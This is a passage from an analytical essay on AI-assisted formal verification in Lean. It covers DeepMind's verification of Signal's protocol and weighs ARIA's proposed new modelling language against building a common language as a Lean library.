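The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 5.3 million of the lines concern individual machine instructions and 1.2 million concern the protocol. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower total of over three million lines, so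 the figure probably depends on what one counts.

The project took four weeks, and people were still heavily involved. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reported that experts reviewed every specification and that the agents marked about 1% of the code for people to recheck. Tom's Hardware quotes the team as saying that most of its effort went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code also sped up the project, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

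To check that the specifications were not too weak, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved both faulty versions insecure. They found no new vulnerabilities in the current code, according to a Wired article that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team analysed a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole Signal library. The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptographic components are correct, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Swarat Chaudhuri, the paper's first author, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

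Some of the proofs are computational in the cryptographic sense, meaning they limit the probability that an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds. The keys are random, but the attacker's choices have no assigned probabilities. The team therefore probably had to combine probability and nondeterminism in Lean, and combining them is one of ARIA's main requirements. The team did not need to model continuous change, because a processor works in discrete steps.

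### What a common language could add

Suppose people use *n* modelling languages and want to move models between any two of them. Direct translation takes up to *n*(*n* − 1) one-way translators, because each language needs one to every other. With a common language, each needs only one translator into it and one out of it, or 2*n* in all. Ten languages would therefore need up to 90 direct translators, but only 20 with a common language. There would also be fewer translators to fix when one of the ten languages changes, at most two instead of 18.

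AI systems weaken this argument by making translators easy to write. But to trust a translator, somebody must prove that it preserves the meaning of a model, which requires defining what both languages mean within a single framework. This seems a better reason to want a common framework than the number of translators. Neither reason requires the framework to be new, however. If one of the ten languages can express everything that the other nine can, it can be the common language, and 18 translators are enough.

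A translation can lose meaning in ways that make the provable conclusions too weak or too strong. Suppose an AI system translates the twice-tested valve into a language that records only a range for each step. The lower bound on the chance of agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.40. If the villagers require at least 0.45, the valve meets the requirement, but nobody can prove this from the translated model. That error is on the safe side. Replacing the range for *p* with its midpoint would be unsafe, because a user could then prove that the valve opens at least half the time when the true figure might be 0.4.

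Few existing tools handle chance, ignorance and continuous change together. Lean can define all three, but a modeller would have to build much of the notation for combining them. Providing that notation is the best reason to create a new language, although geolog did not provide it in early 2026 either.

Ammann also argues that developers built today's proof tools for people who edit text files, and that large numbers of AI agents need something closer to a database. The Riemann proof shows that agents can manage with text files on an enormous scale. But the statement they were proving never changed, whereas agents working on a power grid would keep revising a shared model, so a database may still be worth having.

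Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and one of Lean's supporters, argues that the methods behind the recent mathematical results can also verify software, Metz reported in *Cyber Defence*. Barrett has a commercial interest, because he co-founded &Truth, a start-up that uses Lean. Metz added that training AI systems to verify code is significantly harder than training them to do mathematics, and that someone must first specify how the software should behave.

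Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point from inside the verification industry. They were responding to an Anthropic engineer who had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software library, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcomed this as a way to find bugs but said it did not establish that the code was correct. They think the difficult work has moved to specifications, models and the choice of formalism. That supports ARIA's decision to concentrate on modelling, but both work in Lean and do not call for a replacement.

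A new language also starts with no training data. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on the programme's tools, and told ARIA that better models would make the tools more valuable. AlphaProof's 80 million translated statements show that a company can generate training data at that scale. But a company would need a reason to do so for a new language when Lean already has the users, the library and the famous results.

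### The common language as a library

The theorists could also define the common language inside Lean. Each expression, such as "inflow − outflow", would be an object in Lean, and a function would assign it a meaning, such as a set of possible curves. The theorists could then prove once that joining two models gives the right result, or that a translation from Petri nets preserves meaning. Certificates for particular systems would rely on these theorems, and AI systems that can already write Lean could help immediately.

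CSLib is a step in this direction for computer science. Lean FRO (2026) describes it as a shared Lean library for teaching, research and verification, including work with AI. Its steering committee includes Barrett as well as Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. Lean FRO also reports an experiment in which AI helped to verify a safety check in the programming language Move. The work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, but nobody repeated it without AI to test that estimate.

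A Lean library would not provide the fast, shared database that Ammann wants, so it would complement geolog. As in Codd's division, Lean would define what a model means, while geolog would store the model and check routine rules. Someone would still have to design notation and diagrams that a grid engineer can read.

ARIA's plans leave room for this, because it wanted the programme's software to accept Lean proofs. It also asked theory teams for success criteria precise enough for a proof assistant. That did not require them to check their theorems by machine, and ARIA does not seem to have published a list of the teams that do. Before ARIA's grants, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey helped to build Vehicle, a tool that passes specifications of neural networks to the proof assistant Agda. Komendantskaya also worked on using the proof assistant Rocq to check logics that give statements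 numerical values. The Glasgow group GLAIVE wanted a type theory of its own. Lean cannot simply import proofs from Agda or Rocq, so anyone building a Lean library would first have to solve the translation problem within the programme.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

Three teams could model the same waterworks, which has a continuous water level, devices whose failure rates are known only within a range, a shared fuse, and villagers who react to the water level. The first team would use Lean and Mathlib, the second would connect existing tools such as PRISM through AI-written translations, and the third would use ARIA's language. All three would have the same AI model and amount of time.

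The organisers would count the lines that people have to trust, then plant faults in those lines and count how many an engineer finds. They would then replace the pump and measure how much of each proof has to be redone. The speed of the proof search would be a poor measure, because the AI model's training data would have included far more Lean than geolog. If a well-designed Lean library took no more lines than the new language, and engineers found as many faults in it, the case for the new language would depend mainly on its database. The third team could not have started in early December 2026, because ARIA's language still had no published definition.
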